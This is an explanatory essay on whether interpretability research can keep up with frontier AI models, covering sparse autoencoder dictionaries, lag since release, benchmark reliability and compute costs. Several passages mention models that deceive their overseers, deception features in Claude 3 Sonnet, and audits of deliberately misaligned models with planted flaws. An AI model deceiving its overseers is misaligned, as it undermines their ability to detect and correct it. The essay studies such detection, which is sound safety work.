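# Can interpretability keep up with the growth of frontier AI models? Cost, labor and pace

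## What does it mean to say that interpretability cannot keep up?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of billions of numbers that a training process adjusts until the model predicts text well. No programmer chooses those numbers, and nobody can tell why the model gives a particular answer just by reading them. The most ambitious kind of interpretability is mechanistic interpretability, which Bereska and Gavves (2024) describe in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* as reverse engineering what a network has learned into algorithms and concepts that people can understand.

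Safety researchers want such explanations because a model may behave well in a test for reasons that do not hold outside it. One of several objections to relying on them is economic. Explaining a model takes computing power, skilled people and time, while developers keep replacing their frontier models (the most capable at a given date) with larger ones. If the work of explaining grows faster than the resources available for it, interpretability falls further behind with each generation.

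### Features, dictionaries, circuits and probes

While a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. One can picture each list as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Much of the field works on the hypothesis that a concept a person could name corresponds to a direction in that space, which researchers call a feature. The further the arrow reaches in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

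A single neuron (one number in the list) usually responds to many unrelated things instead of standing for one concept. This happens because networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. They have room to do so because a space of thousands of dimensions contains a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other, whereas a plane has room for only two directions at right angles. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, recalls that his company, Anthropic, ran into this problem when it began to study the insides of language models.

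The usual remedy is to learn a dictionary, that is, a list of features for some part of the model. A sparse autoencoder, a small network with two layers, produces it. The first layer turns the activations x into a very long list of values f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, nearly all of them zero. The second layer tries to rebuild the activations from the few values that are not zero:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

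Here x̂ is the reconstruction, b is a constant and dᵢ is the direction for entry i. Training minimizes the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², plus a penalty on the total size of the active entries. The penalty forces the autoencoder to use few of them, and researchers hope that each entry, or latent, will then represent one intelligible thing.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries of this kind on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The largest had about 34 million latents. One latent fires most strongly almost exclusively on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly on things that include similar bridges and other monuments. It also fires on text about the bridge in Japanese, Russian and Greek, and on pictures of it, although the researchers trained the dictionary only on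 text. To test whether the latent affects the model's behavior, they held it at ten times its highest normal value, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

A feature is one part of an explanation, and a circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one behavior. In Amodei's example, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas activates a "Dallas" feature, which triggers a "Texas" feature. The "Texas" feature and "capital" then together trigger "Austin".

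A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one chosen property, such as whether a text concerns weapons. Templeton and colleagues point out that a dictionary is a one-time expense that yields millions of features, whereas a probe may need its own set of labeled examples for every concept. For a single question, a probe is usually cheaper.

### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the case from cost and pace has four premises and a conclusion.

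1. Explaining a model uses up computing power, skilled labor, the attention of the people who have to understand the explanation, and calendar time.
2. Each larger model needs more of these than the one before.
3. The supply grows more slowly than the need.
4. Findings about a model lose much of their value when a new model replaces it.
5. Therefore the explanation of a frontier model will be incomplete when it matters, for instance when its developer decides whether to release it.

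A little notation makes it easier to see which premise does what. Let W be the work that a complete explanation of the new model would take, s the work that analysts and their machines can supply per month, T the months available before the decision, and k the share of the new model that findings about its predecessor already explain. The share explained by the date of the decision is then roughly

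c = k + sT/W

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nothing carries over (k = 0), that T stays the same, and that W doubles with each generation while s grows by half. Then c shrinks by a quarter each time. A field that could explain 40 percent of one model would explain 30 percent of the next and about 17 percent of the one two generations after that. Now let findings carry over, so that whatever share of a model the field had explained, four fifths of that share is already explained in its successor. For the second model k is then 0.32, and c rises from 40 percent to 62 and then to about 72, although new work becomes dearer at the same rate as before. Only with the fifth model would c begin to fall. The fourth premise therefore carries as much weight as the second and third, though critics of interpretability rarely argue for it.

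The notation also makes the argument look a little tidier than it is, because W combines inputs that can't be freely exchanged for one another. A shortage of any one input can hold up the work, as when a laboratory has plenty of chips but too few analysts, and this makes it easier to conclude that interpretability cannot keep up. On the other hand, where an AI system can do an analyst's job, computing power can substitute for labor, and a shortage of people matters less.

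An incomplete explanation of a model may still be useful. To conclude that it is useless, a critic also has to argue that the decision at hand needs a complete explanation, or something close to it. That is plainly true for enumerative safety, the strategy of listing all of a model's features and inspecting the list for dangerous ones, because a list with large gaps offers little assurance about the features it omits. For other uses of interpretability, the critic has to defend that premise separately.

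### Who has argued it

Most of the material for the argument that interpretability cannot keep up comes from two critiques, though neither sets out the whole argument and both mix it with other kinds of objections. Objections that would still hold if computing power and expert labor were free are not part of this argument.

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a long forum post, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) makes several claims about the limits of interpretability. The broadest concerns enumerative safety. Because of superposition, one would have to go through all sets of neurons in a network instead of single neurons, or worse, all directions, which Segerie calls "totally computationally intractable". The most concrete claim concerns a circuit that Wang and colleagues described in 2022 in GPT-2 small, a tiny model by present standards. The circuit explains why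 the model completes a certain kind of sentence with the name "Mary" and not "John". Segerie estimates that it would take a three-hour video to understand the circuit and the method behind it, and that this would explain only a single token, not why the model was considering those two names in the first place.

To assess pace, Segerie uses researcher Evan Hubinger's ladder of eight levels of interpretability. Only the top two would help against a model that deceives its overseers, and Segerie judged that the field had reached level two by August 2023. The post also repeats Stephen Casper's complaint that interpretability work does not scale and depends too much on human effort. It gives an example close to the fourth premise. The image generator DALL-E 2 could not spell words, but two months later a rival called Imagen could. Nobody had looked inside the models to find out why.

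On labor, however, Segerie argues in the post that interpretability absorbs too many people. At one training program in June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects were on interpretability, and Segerie thought that much of this talent would do more good elsewhere, notably in governance. This argument is about where scarce researchers should work, and it fits poorly with the idea that too few of them are entering the field.

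Of these claims, the one about checking all directions has held up worst. A sparse autoencoder learns a list of useful directions through ordinary training, rather than testing directions one after another. Templeton and colleagues learned such a list for a commercial model nine months after the post appeared. In a later review of the post, Segerie concedes that some of its claims are now incorrect and reports more optimism about feasibility, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, but maintains that big problems remain.

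In a reply to the post, a commenter who had worked on circuit complexity made a more theoretical version of the claim. He or she expected the problem to be very hard in general, because writing down everything an arbitrary circuit does takes time exponential in the number of its inputs (with 100 yes-or-no inputs there are 2¹⁰⁰ cases). *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a forum post, gives what seems to be the right answer, which is that intractable behavior can be possible in principle without occurring in the special class of networks that training produces. How quickly explanations become harder for those networks has to be measured.

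The rest of Segerie's objections have nothing to do with cost, and would still stand if every model could be explained instantly and for free. Segerie argues that a feature, like an atom, is not dangerous in itself, and that dangerous properties such as the ability to hack belong to the whole system. The other objections are that most goals of interpretability are easier to reach without it, that understanding models may help people build more powerful ones, and that it would be better to build systems that don't need such inspection.

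Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, also make three points about the effort and money that interpretability takes. First, the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp and work with fills perhaps a paragraph, less than a kilobyte. They think a compression of more than a billion to one is unlikely to succeed, since a model that could be summarized so briefly need not have been so large. Second, in 2023 DeepMind researchers studied a specific task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. After an "intensive, months-long effort", they found a group of components that seemed responsible, but the components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Third, companies and institutes have put talent and millions of dollars into the field for over a decade, and Hendrycks and Hiscott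 judge the returns to be close to zero.

The Chinchilla case is the best evidence of the three because it specifies a model, a task and a duration, but it is only one study using 2023 methods. The point about compression is weaker. Even if a paragraph cannot explain everything a model does, it may well be enough to answer one question about the model. The verdict on returns is about the quality of findings, since making them cheaper would not help if they do not hold up. Most of the essay is also about quality. It argues that neural networks are complex systems like the weather, which nobody predicts molecule by molecule, that simple explanations leave out the rare cases where the danger often lies, and that researchers should study patterns across many neurons instead.

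In another reply to Segerie, a commenter also distinguished the quality of explanations from the labor needed to produce them. The commenter thought mechanistic interpretability was very far from ambitious success, because published explanations, even of hand-picked parts of a model, usually recovered less performance than a much smaller model would have. Decent explanations of randomly chosen parts would count as real progress, the commenter added, even if they were extremely labor-intensive. On this view, the amount of labor is a secondary problem. The view has some merit, because all the premises above depend on more work producing more explanation. Where a method produces wrong explanations, a larger budget will not help interpretability keep up.

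Richard Ngo objected in a reply to Segerie that one cannot judge a young science by its foreseeable uses. Segerie answered that this argument would justify any line of research. Both have a point, but Ngo's matters more for an argument from cost, because the costs observed in 2023 reflect the methods used then.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes, without endorsing, a milder position. This position grants that understanding has value but holds that, at this early stage, gathering messy evidence is a better use of resources than stopping to work out deeper theories. On this view, other work should come first for now, but interpretability could still succeed.

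### Three standards: coverage, lag and sufficiency

Much of the disagreement arises because people mean different things by "keeping up." It helps to distinguish three standards.

Coverage is the share of a model's features or behaviors that researchers have explained. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet covers most of the model or almost none of it, depending on the denominator. Templeton and colleagues report that their dictionaries accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. They also found features for about 60 percent of the London boroughs, all of which the model can list. Amodei writes of over 30 million features found, against perhaps a billion or more concepts in even a small model, which is coverage of about 3 percent. Even that is generous, because roughly 65 percent of the dictionary's 34 million latents never fired on a test sample of ten million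 tokens. The remaining 12 million or so are about 1 percent of a billion.

Lag is the time between a model's release and the first published interpretability result on it. Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet on March 4, 2024, and its interpretability paper on the model is dated May 21, a lag of 78 days. That is quick, but the researchers worked for the developer and did not have to wait for outside access. A result published after release also comes too late to inform the decision to release, unless the developer had it internally beforehand.

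An explanation is sufficient for a decision if it answers the question the decision depends on, reliably enough and in time. Suppose a developer must decide whether a model is safe to release and wants to know whether it will deceive its users. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary contains features for deception, secrecy and biding one's time. But Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying to people in the real world are different things. The dictionary would therefore not have answered the developer's question, even though it had a short lag and, by at least one measure, respectable coverage.

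A probe, by contrast, can cover almost none of a model and still be sufficient for a particular task. Suppose that within days of finishing a model, a developer trains a probe to recognize requests for help with biological weapons. The probe reveals nothing about the rest of the model, but if it makes few enough mistakes, it is sufficient for deciding whether to block a given request. It would be no use for finding a dangerous tendency that nobody had thought to look for, and a dictionary's wider coverage might still prove useful there. On the narrower kind of task, the record so far is discouraging for dictionaries. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a DeepMind test in which sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in user prompts.

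Results of this kind have tempted researchers to give up on coverage and aim only for sufficiency. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, criticizes this shift. It argues that interpretability carries an overhead that methods looking only at a model's outputs do not, yet has to compete with them on the same task. This competition favors work that scores well, which may not be the work that improves understanding of how the model functions.

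## How has interpretability advanced since 2020 compared with the models of the day?

Lag is the easiest of the three standards to trace over time because models and papers both have dates. Interpretability's lag has shrunk a great deal since 2020, with most of the reduction coming before the middle of 2024. Coverage is much harder to trace because researchers have measured it in too many different ways for the figures to be compared over time.

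### From image networks to a trillion parameters

Mechanistic interpretability began with models that recognize images. Amodei dates this early era to 2014–2020. In one example he gives, researchers found single neurons that responded to wheels and others that responded to cars, and worked out that a car neuron takes input from wheel neurons that fire for the area below the car. By 2020, much of this work concerned InceptionV1, a network Google had built in 2014. Also in 2020, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

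Interpretability work on language models started almost from nothing. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a website where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, lists *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* under December 2021. The paper examines small versions of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, with only the attention layers that move information between words. Amodei recalls that the team quickly found mechanisms for copying and for matching sequences. The "Mary" circuit that Wang and colleagues described in 2022 was a step up because it was found in GPT-2 small, a model that people actually used, though OpenAI had released it back in February 2019.

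The two best-known results of 2023 came from models of very different sizes. DeepMind studied Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, while Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* extracted a dictionary from a model with one layer and 512 neurons. Anthropic deliberately chose a toy model to develop the technique, according to *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire. By then GPT-4 had been on the market for months, and Templeton and colleagues recall a major concern that the method might never work on models of that class.

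Eight months later they had trained a dictionary on Claude 3 Sonnet. Within weeks, OpenAI had trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4, at a layer five sixths of the way through the model (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*; preprint June 2024).

In March 2025 Anthropic moved from studying features to studying circuits in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers drew attribution graphs, which show how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. They found, for example, that the model picks a rhyme before it writes the line that leads up to it. Goodfire, a company outside the major AI developers, also presented two dictionaries for DeepSeek R1 in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*. R1 is an openly available Chinese model with 671 billion parameters that works through problems at length before it answers.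 Goodfire described the dictionaries as the first public ones for a reasoning model, or for any model of that size. In December, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) supplied dictionaries for every layer of every Gemma 3 model, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

In 2026, Goodfire trained a dictionary on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters, using one layer's activations for three billion tokens (words or pieces of words). *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides features for each layer of several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, roughly as Gemma Scope 2 does for Gemma.

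Anthropic also tried two methods that are not dictionaries in the usual sense. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one of them, which replaces the long list of latents with ordinary prose. One copy of the model receives an activation and writes a short text about it. A second copy, cut off at the layer the activation came from, rebuilds the activation from that text alone, and training rewards the pair for a close reconstruction. The researchers used this method in a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model had sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The texts suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

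The other new method is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026 with a summary, *A global workspace in language models*. For each layer, it measures how a small change in an activation would alter the model's final layer, at the current word and later ones, and averages the effect over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J. Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's last step gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to output. For example, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", although neither word appeared in the prompt or answer.

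| Date | Result | Subject model and its release | A leading model then | Time since release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Circuits linking wheel and car neurons | InceptionV1, an image network (2014) | GPT-3 | about 6 years |
| Dec. 2021 | Mechanisms for copying and matching | Small attention-only transformers, made for research | GPT-3 | does not apply |
| 2022 | Circuit behind the choice of a name | GPT-2 small, about 0.1 billion parameters (Feb. 2019) | GPT-3.5 | almost 4 years |
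| 2023 | Circuit for one task | Chinchilla, 70 billion (announced 2022) | GPT-4 | over 1 year |
| 2023 | Dictionary | One-layer model with 512 neurons, made for research | GPT-4 | does not apply |
| May 2024 | Dictionary, 34 million latents, one layer | Claude 3 Sonnet, size undisclosed (March 2024) | Claude 3 Opus | 11 weeks |
| June 2024 | Dictionary, 16 million latents, one layer | GPT-4, size undisclosed (March 2023) | GPT-4o | 15 months |
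| March 2025 | Attribution graphs | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size undisclosed (autumn 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 5 months |
| 2025 | Two dictionaries | DeepSeek R1, 671 billion (Jan. 2025) | o3 | 2 months or more |
| Dec. 2025 | Dictionaries for every layer | Gemma 3, up to 27 billion (March 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 months |
| By May 2026 | Dictionary, one layer | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion (Nov. 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 | at most 7 months |
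| May 2026 | Explanations in prose | Claude Opus 4.6, size undisclosed (Feb. 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 months |
| July 2026 | Jacobian lens | Claude Sonnet 4.5, size undisclosed (Sept. 2025) | Claude Mythos 5 | 9 months |

The last column is an upper limit on the lag, since somebody may have published an earlier, smaller result on the same model. Up to 2023, researchers worked either on toy models they had built or on models that were more than a year old. Since then, most of the intervals have been shorter than ten months. For Claude Opus 4.6, the published interval is longer than the actual delay, because Anthropic's staff had the explanations before the model was released.

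But the lag stopped falling after 2024. Eleven weeks is still the shortest firmly dated interval in the table, and for two of the results from the past year the interval was nine months. Researchers also choose which models to study, often for convenience, so a long interval may only reflect a lack of urgency. For instance, Anthropic had newer models than Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it published the Jacobian lens.

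The gap in size between the models researchers interpret and frontier models has closed more completely. Goodfire estimates that today's frontier models have more than a trillion parameters, and Kimi K2 Thinking, which researchers have interpreted in part, is about that large. But the feature dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Kimi K2 Thinking each cover only one layer of the model. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer, but only for models of up to 27 billion parameters.

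### How fast the frontier moved

The significance of a nine-month lag depends on how fast the frontier changes. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four to six. Over six years, that is growth of about 15,000-fold, or from 4,000-fold to 47,000-fold across the interval. The largest training run in the estimate, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or arithmetic operations.

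The supply of AI chips, some of which interpretability researchers also need, has grown more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year.

Training compute doesn't directly measure a model's capability. Epoch's Capabilities Index estimates capability by combining the results of many benchmarks into one score. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scores 167.

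The research organization METR uses a more tangible unit, the time human experts take to complete software tasks at which an AI model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that this time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) supported the speed-up, putting the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, although METR later cut its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. GPT-4 had a horizon of three and a half minutes. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested three years later, reached at least 16 hours, which is about eight doublings, or one every four and a half months.

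These measures also have flaws. For version 1.1, METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had previously measured and left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the old and new values do not form a single series. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. But nobody disputes the direction, and the rates can be used to express a lag in more meaningful terms than months.

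At Epoch's rate, frontier training compute grows about 1.4-fold in the 11 weeks that Templeton and colleagues needed for Claude 3 Sonnet. It grows 3.3-fold in nine months, and would have grown about 400-fold in the nearly four years between GPT-2 small and the "Mary" circuit. So interpretability has moved from studying models several generations old to studying models about one generation old. This progress would be reversed only if frontier models advanced faster or interpretability research slowed down. Faster frontier progress is a real possibility, because the time horizon now doubles about twice in nine months, whereas at the older rate of one doubling every seven months it would have doubled little more than once.

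### Why there is no index of interpretability

Interpretability has no measure in general use comparable to Epoch's index or METR's time horizon, so the evidence above doesn't show that researchers understand a larger share of the latest model than they did of its predecessors.

The main reason is that interpretability has no known correct answers to score results against. METR can score an AI model because a program either works or doesn't, but there is no list of a model's concepts against which to check a dictionary's latent for sarcasm. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) starts from this problem. Since a language model's true features are unknown, nobody can tell directly how well a dictionary has captured them. Templeton and colleagues also had no gold-standard measure of quality, so they used the quantity that training minimizes, having found that dictionaries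 with low values tended to contain intelligible features.

Researchers have therefore used proxies, the simplest of which is the number of features found. This rose from thousands to tens of millions between 2023 and 2024, but the rise doesn't necessarily show progress, because researchers set the size of a dictionary before training begins. The count also includes latents that never fire. Gao and colleagues reduced these to 7 percent with two changes to the training procedure, so their dictionary for GPT-4 has more live latents (nearly 15 million) than the one for Claude 3 Sonnet, which has twice as many latents in total. Amodei's figure of a billion or more concepts, the total against which any such count would be compared, is a guess.

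Variance explained avoids the problem of the unknown total. It is

1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation and x̂, as before, the reconstruction of x. A value of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet reached at least 0.65, and the natural language autoencoders of 2026 reached 0.6 to 0.8. It would be wrong to read these two figures as a plateau or as a small advance, because they come from different models, different layers and quite different kinds of explanation.

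A high value also doesn't guarantee understanding. In an extreme case described by Gao and colleagues, a dictionary with unlimited latents could keep a separate entry for every possible activation, and so reconstruct them all perfectly without explaining any of them. The prose explanations have a milder form of the same problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they sometimes contain false claims about the prompt, such as naming a particular king when the prompt mentioned only his dynasty. The general theme is usually right, which may be enough to rebuild much of the activation. There may also be a limit to how accurate reconstruction can get. When Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the errors of their GPT-4 dictionaries, the fit was much better if they assumed that some error would remain however much computing power they used. They estimated this remaining error at about 9 percent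 of the variance.

Some parts of an activation matter more to the model's behavior than others, but variance explained weighs them only by size. A better test is to replace the original activations with the reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts text. The usual baseline for this test had been to set the layer's activations to zero, which damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Against that baseline, the GPT-4 dictionary preserves 98.2 percent of performance. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts text as poorly as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction in place. They found that it would take 10 percent of the compute used to train GPT-4, a setback of about 17 months at Epoch's growth rate for training compute.

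This compute equivalent is the closest thing to an index anyone has proposed, because it expresses the quality of an explanation in the same unit as the growth of frontier models. It doesn't measure whether a person can understand the latents. To measure that too, Gao and colleagues suggest rebuilding the activations from written explanations of the latents instead of the latents themselves, then measuring the loss again. We would need such figures for every layer of successive frontier models, not just one layer of GPT-4, to tell whether coverage is rising.

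Scoring the explanations is difficult too. One automated method has a language model predict where a feature will fire from its explanation. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" gets a high score because the method mostly rewards catching every case where the feature fires and hardly penalizes false alarms. The score becomes less trustworthy as dictionaries grow and improve, because their features become more specific.

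Another approach is to count explained behaviors instead of features. In 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and expected a model to contain millions. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's announcement of the attribution graphs, said that the company did not understand how models do most of what they do. However, a count of behaviors has no natural unit. Completing a sentence with "Mary" and planning a poem each count as one behavior, and it is unclear how many of either would add up to something like a tendency to deceive.

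When there is no known answer to check interpretability findings against, researchers can create one by planting a flaw in a model. In the exercise Amodei describes, one team gave a model a hidden flaw and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an automated version, in which AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. The agents found the root cause more often when they could use natural language autoencoders, and could do so even without seeing the data that had caused the problem. Tests like these make it clear who was right, but they measure sufficiency more than coverage. A planted flaw may also be easier to find than one that arose by itself, and finding one flaw gives little idea of how many others would be missed.

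The Jacobian lens is an especially clear example of the coverage problem. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the lens, reports that most of a model's features lie outside the part the lens can read. The lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Even so, it may well be more useful for an audit than a dictionary with far better coverage, which is another reason a single number could hardly rank the methods in the table.

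### What the benchmarks measure

SAEBench is the standard tool for comparing dictionaries. Each of its tests measures one property that a good dictionary should have. One checks whether a handful of latents is enough to recognize a concept such as a language or a profession. In another, spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier on biased examples, such as a set in which all the doctors are men. They then delete the latents most associated with the irrelevant attribute and measure how much of the bias disappears. A third, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether deleting the latents for one profession leaves the classifiers for other professions unaffected.

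Chanin audited six of these tests, first running each one five times on the same dictionary. A reliable test should give nearly the same score each time, and some did. But one common version of targeted probe perturbation averaged only 0.094, and two dictionaries' scores would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to separate them reliably.

Chanin then tested dictionaries at intervals during training. At one setting, the scores for both spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one. To check whether the scores reflect quality at all, Chanin also used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, since only artificial activations allow a dictionary to be checked against the correct features. At some settings, spurious correlation removal gave higher scores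 to dictionaries that had recovered the known features less well. Chanin concludes that nobody should use either test to evaluate dictionaries.

The remaining tests can distinguish very different designs but are less reliable for the small variations that researchers usually compare. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each. Only seven of 34 measures could separate differences between the variants from chance differences between training runs, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction. The most reliable of the other tests uses 113 sets of examples where its predecessor used five, so better benchmarks seem possible with more effort.

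Noisy benchmark scores can also slow research. Researchers improve dictionaries through many small comparisons, and each new design builds on the last winner. If some designs win because of noise, they spend time on improvements that do not exist and may discard real ones. Even a much better SAEBench would not measure coverage of frontier models. Chanin ran the audit's main tests on dictionaries for one layer of Gemma-2-2b, a model with about two billion parameters, and a higher score there means only a better dictionary for that layer.

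## What does it cost to train a dictionary for a large model?

Published figures suggest that the dictionaries researchers have trained for large models cost a small fraction of what the models themselves cost to train. A dictionary that captured nearly all of a large model's features would cost far more. It could cost about as much as training the model or thousands of times more, depending on how many features each layer holds, which nobody knows.

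### From text to features

Researchers first run the model they want to interpret on billions of tokens of text and save its activations. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind did this for Gemma 2. In Gemma 2 9B, which has nine billion parameters, an activation typically consists of 3,584 numbers. At four bytes per number, the activations for 8 billion tokens at a single place in the model fill about 110 terabytes. The researchers wanted activations from three places in every layer: the output of the attention part, the output of the part that processes each token separately, and the running total that the layer passes to the next one.

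Lieberum and colleagues calculate that storing the activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs a tenth or less of running the model again to regenerate them. Stored activations also let them train many dictionaries with different settings on the same data. A team that already knows its settings, or is short of disk space, may do better to feed the activations straight into the autoencoder.

The next step is to shuffle the activations. Neighboring tokens come from the same document, so an autoencoder that reads them in order may learn patterns that exist only because of the order. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) explains how this simple task became a problem. For its 2023 study of a one-layer model, the company had 100 billion activations of one kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes. It first divided the shuffling among many jobs, but each job had to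 read the whole dataset to pick out its share, and the shuffle eventually took days.

The solution is to split the data into piles small enough to shuffle in memory. Each job reads its own part of the data, shuffles it and splits it into, say, 100 files. The first files from all the jobs together make up a pile a hundredth the size of the original, which may fit into one machine's memory for a final shuffle. If it doesn't, the engineers split it again. With 100 gigabytes of memory per job, two passes can shuffle 10 terabytes and four can shuffle 100 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). Lieberum and colleagues shuffled only in batches of about a million activations. They suspected that a perfect shuffle would not improve the results much, but they didn't test this.

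The third step is training the autoencoder. It has only two layers, so it may process data faster than the disks can supply it. To train one dictionary on Gemma 2 9B at full speed, Lieberum and colleagues had to read more than a gigabyte per second, so they shared one stream of data among several training runs. A dictionary with 131,000 latents processed 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that rate, 8 billion tokens take about a day.

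At this point each latent is only a direction, and somebody still has to find out what it represents. Anthropic runs the finished dictionary over another 100 million tokens. For each latent, it records the tokens that activate the latent most strongly, plus ten times as many chosen at random from all the tokens that activate it. It then computes how strongly the latent fires on the text around each example. This takes little arithmetic compared with training, but the examples are scattered across the dataset, and fetching them efficiently is hard when there are millions of latents. Problems like these led Anthropic to expect engineering to be one of the main bottlenecks in interpretability.

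### Published figures

Gemma Scope gives the most complete account of the resources used in training. The suite contains more than 400 dictionaries, or over 2,000 counting versions that differ only in how many latents are active at a time. They cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model. Lieberum and colleagues trained each dictionary on 4 to 16 billion tokens and stored about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations. In total, they used over 20 percent as much computing power as OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

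GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so Gemma Scope, which used at least a fifth as much compute, took at least 6.3 × 10²². Google trained Gemma 2 9B, the larger of the two models that Gemma Scope fully covers, on 8 trillion tokens. By the common rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token, that took about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The whole suite therefore took at least about 15 percent as much compute as Gemma 2 9B. That is a lot for a research project, though it produced a great many dictionaries, not just one per layer.

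For Gemma Scope 2, a larger successor to Gemma Scope that covers five Gemma 3 models, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters, more than 20 times as many as the five models have combined. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team had by then given fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Spending on dictionaries therefore doesn't necessarily indicate much confidence in the method.

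The developers of closed models disclose less. Anthropic keeps the size of Claude 3 Sonnet secret for safety and competitive reasons, and Templeton and colleagues left the units off some of their plots. They do report the share of dead latents, which never fire. It was only about 2 percent in the dictionary with 1 million latents and 35 percent in the one with 4 million, compared with the 65 percent mentioned earlier for the one with 34 million. The largest dictionary was therefore about eight times the size of the one with 4 million latents but had only between four and five times as many working latents. A dead latent uses as much computing power as a live one unless the software can skip it.

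For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues trained their 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens. OpenAI has not published the length of GPT-4's activation vectors. If each contains 10,000 to 20,000 numbers, the formula below gives 0.8 to 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP for training the dictionary. That is less than 1 percent of the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4's training, but it again covers only a single layer.

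### A formula for the cost

Each of a sparse autoencoder's two layers is a table of weights, with as many entries as there are latents times the width of the activation (how many numbers it contains). Every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so processing a token takes 4 × latents × width FLOP. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight and takes about twice as much again. In total,

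cost = 12 × latents × width × tokens

Summing this over the dictionaries in Gemma Scope, with four or five versions of each, gives 5 to 6 × 10²² FLOP. That is slightly less than the 6.3 × 10²² FLOP implied by Lieberum and colleagues' figure.

Gemma 3 27B makes a good worked example because Google has disclosed the necessary numbers. It has 62 layers, its activations contain 5,376 numbers, and Google trained it on 14 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb took about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A dictionary with 2²⁰ latents (about a million) and 8 billion training tokens costs

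12 × 1,048,576 × 5,376 × 8,000,000,000 ≈ 5.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

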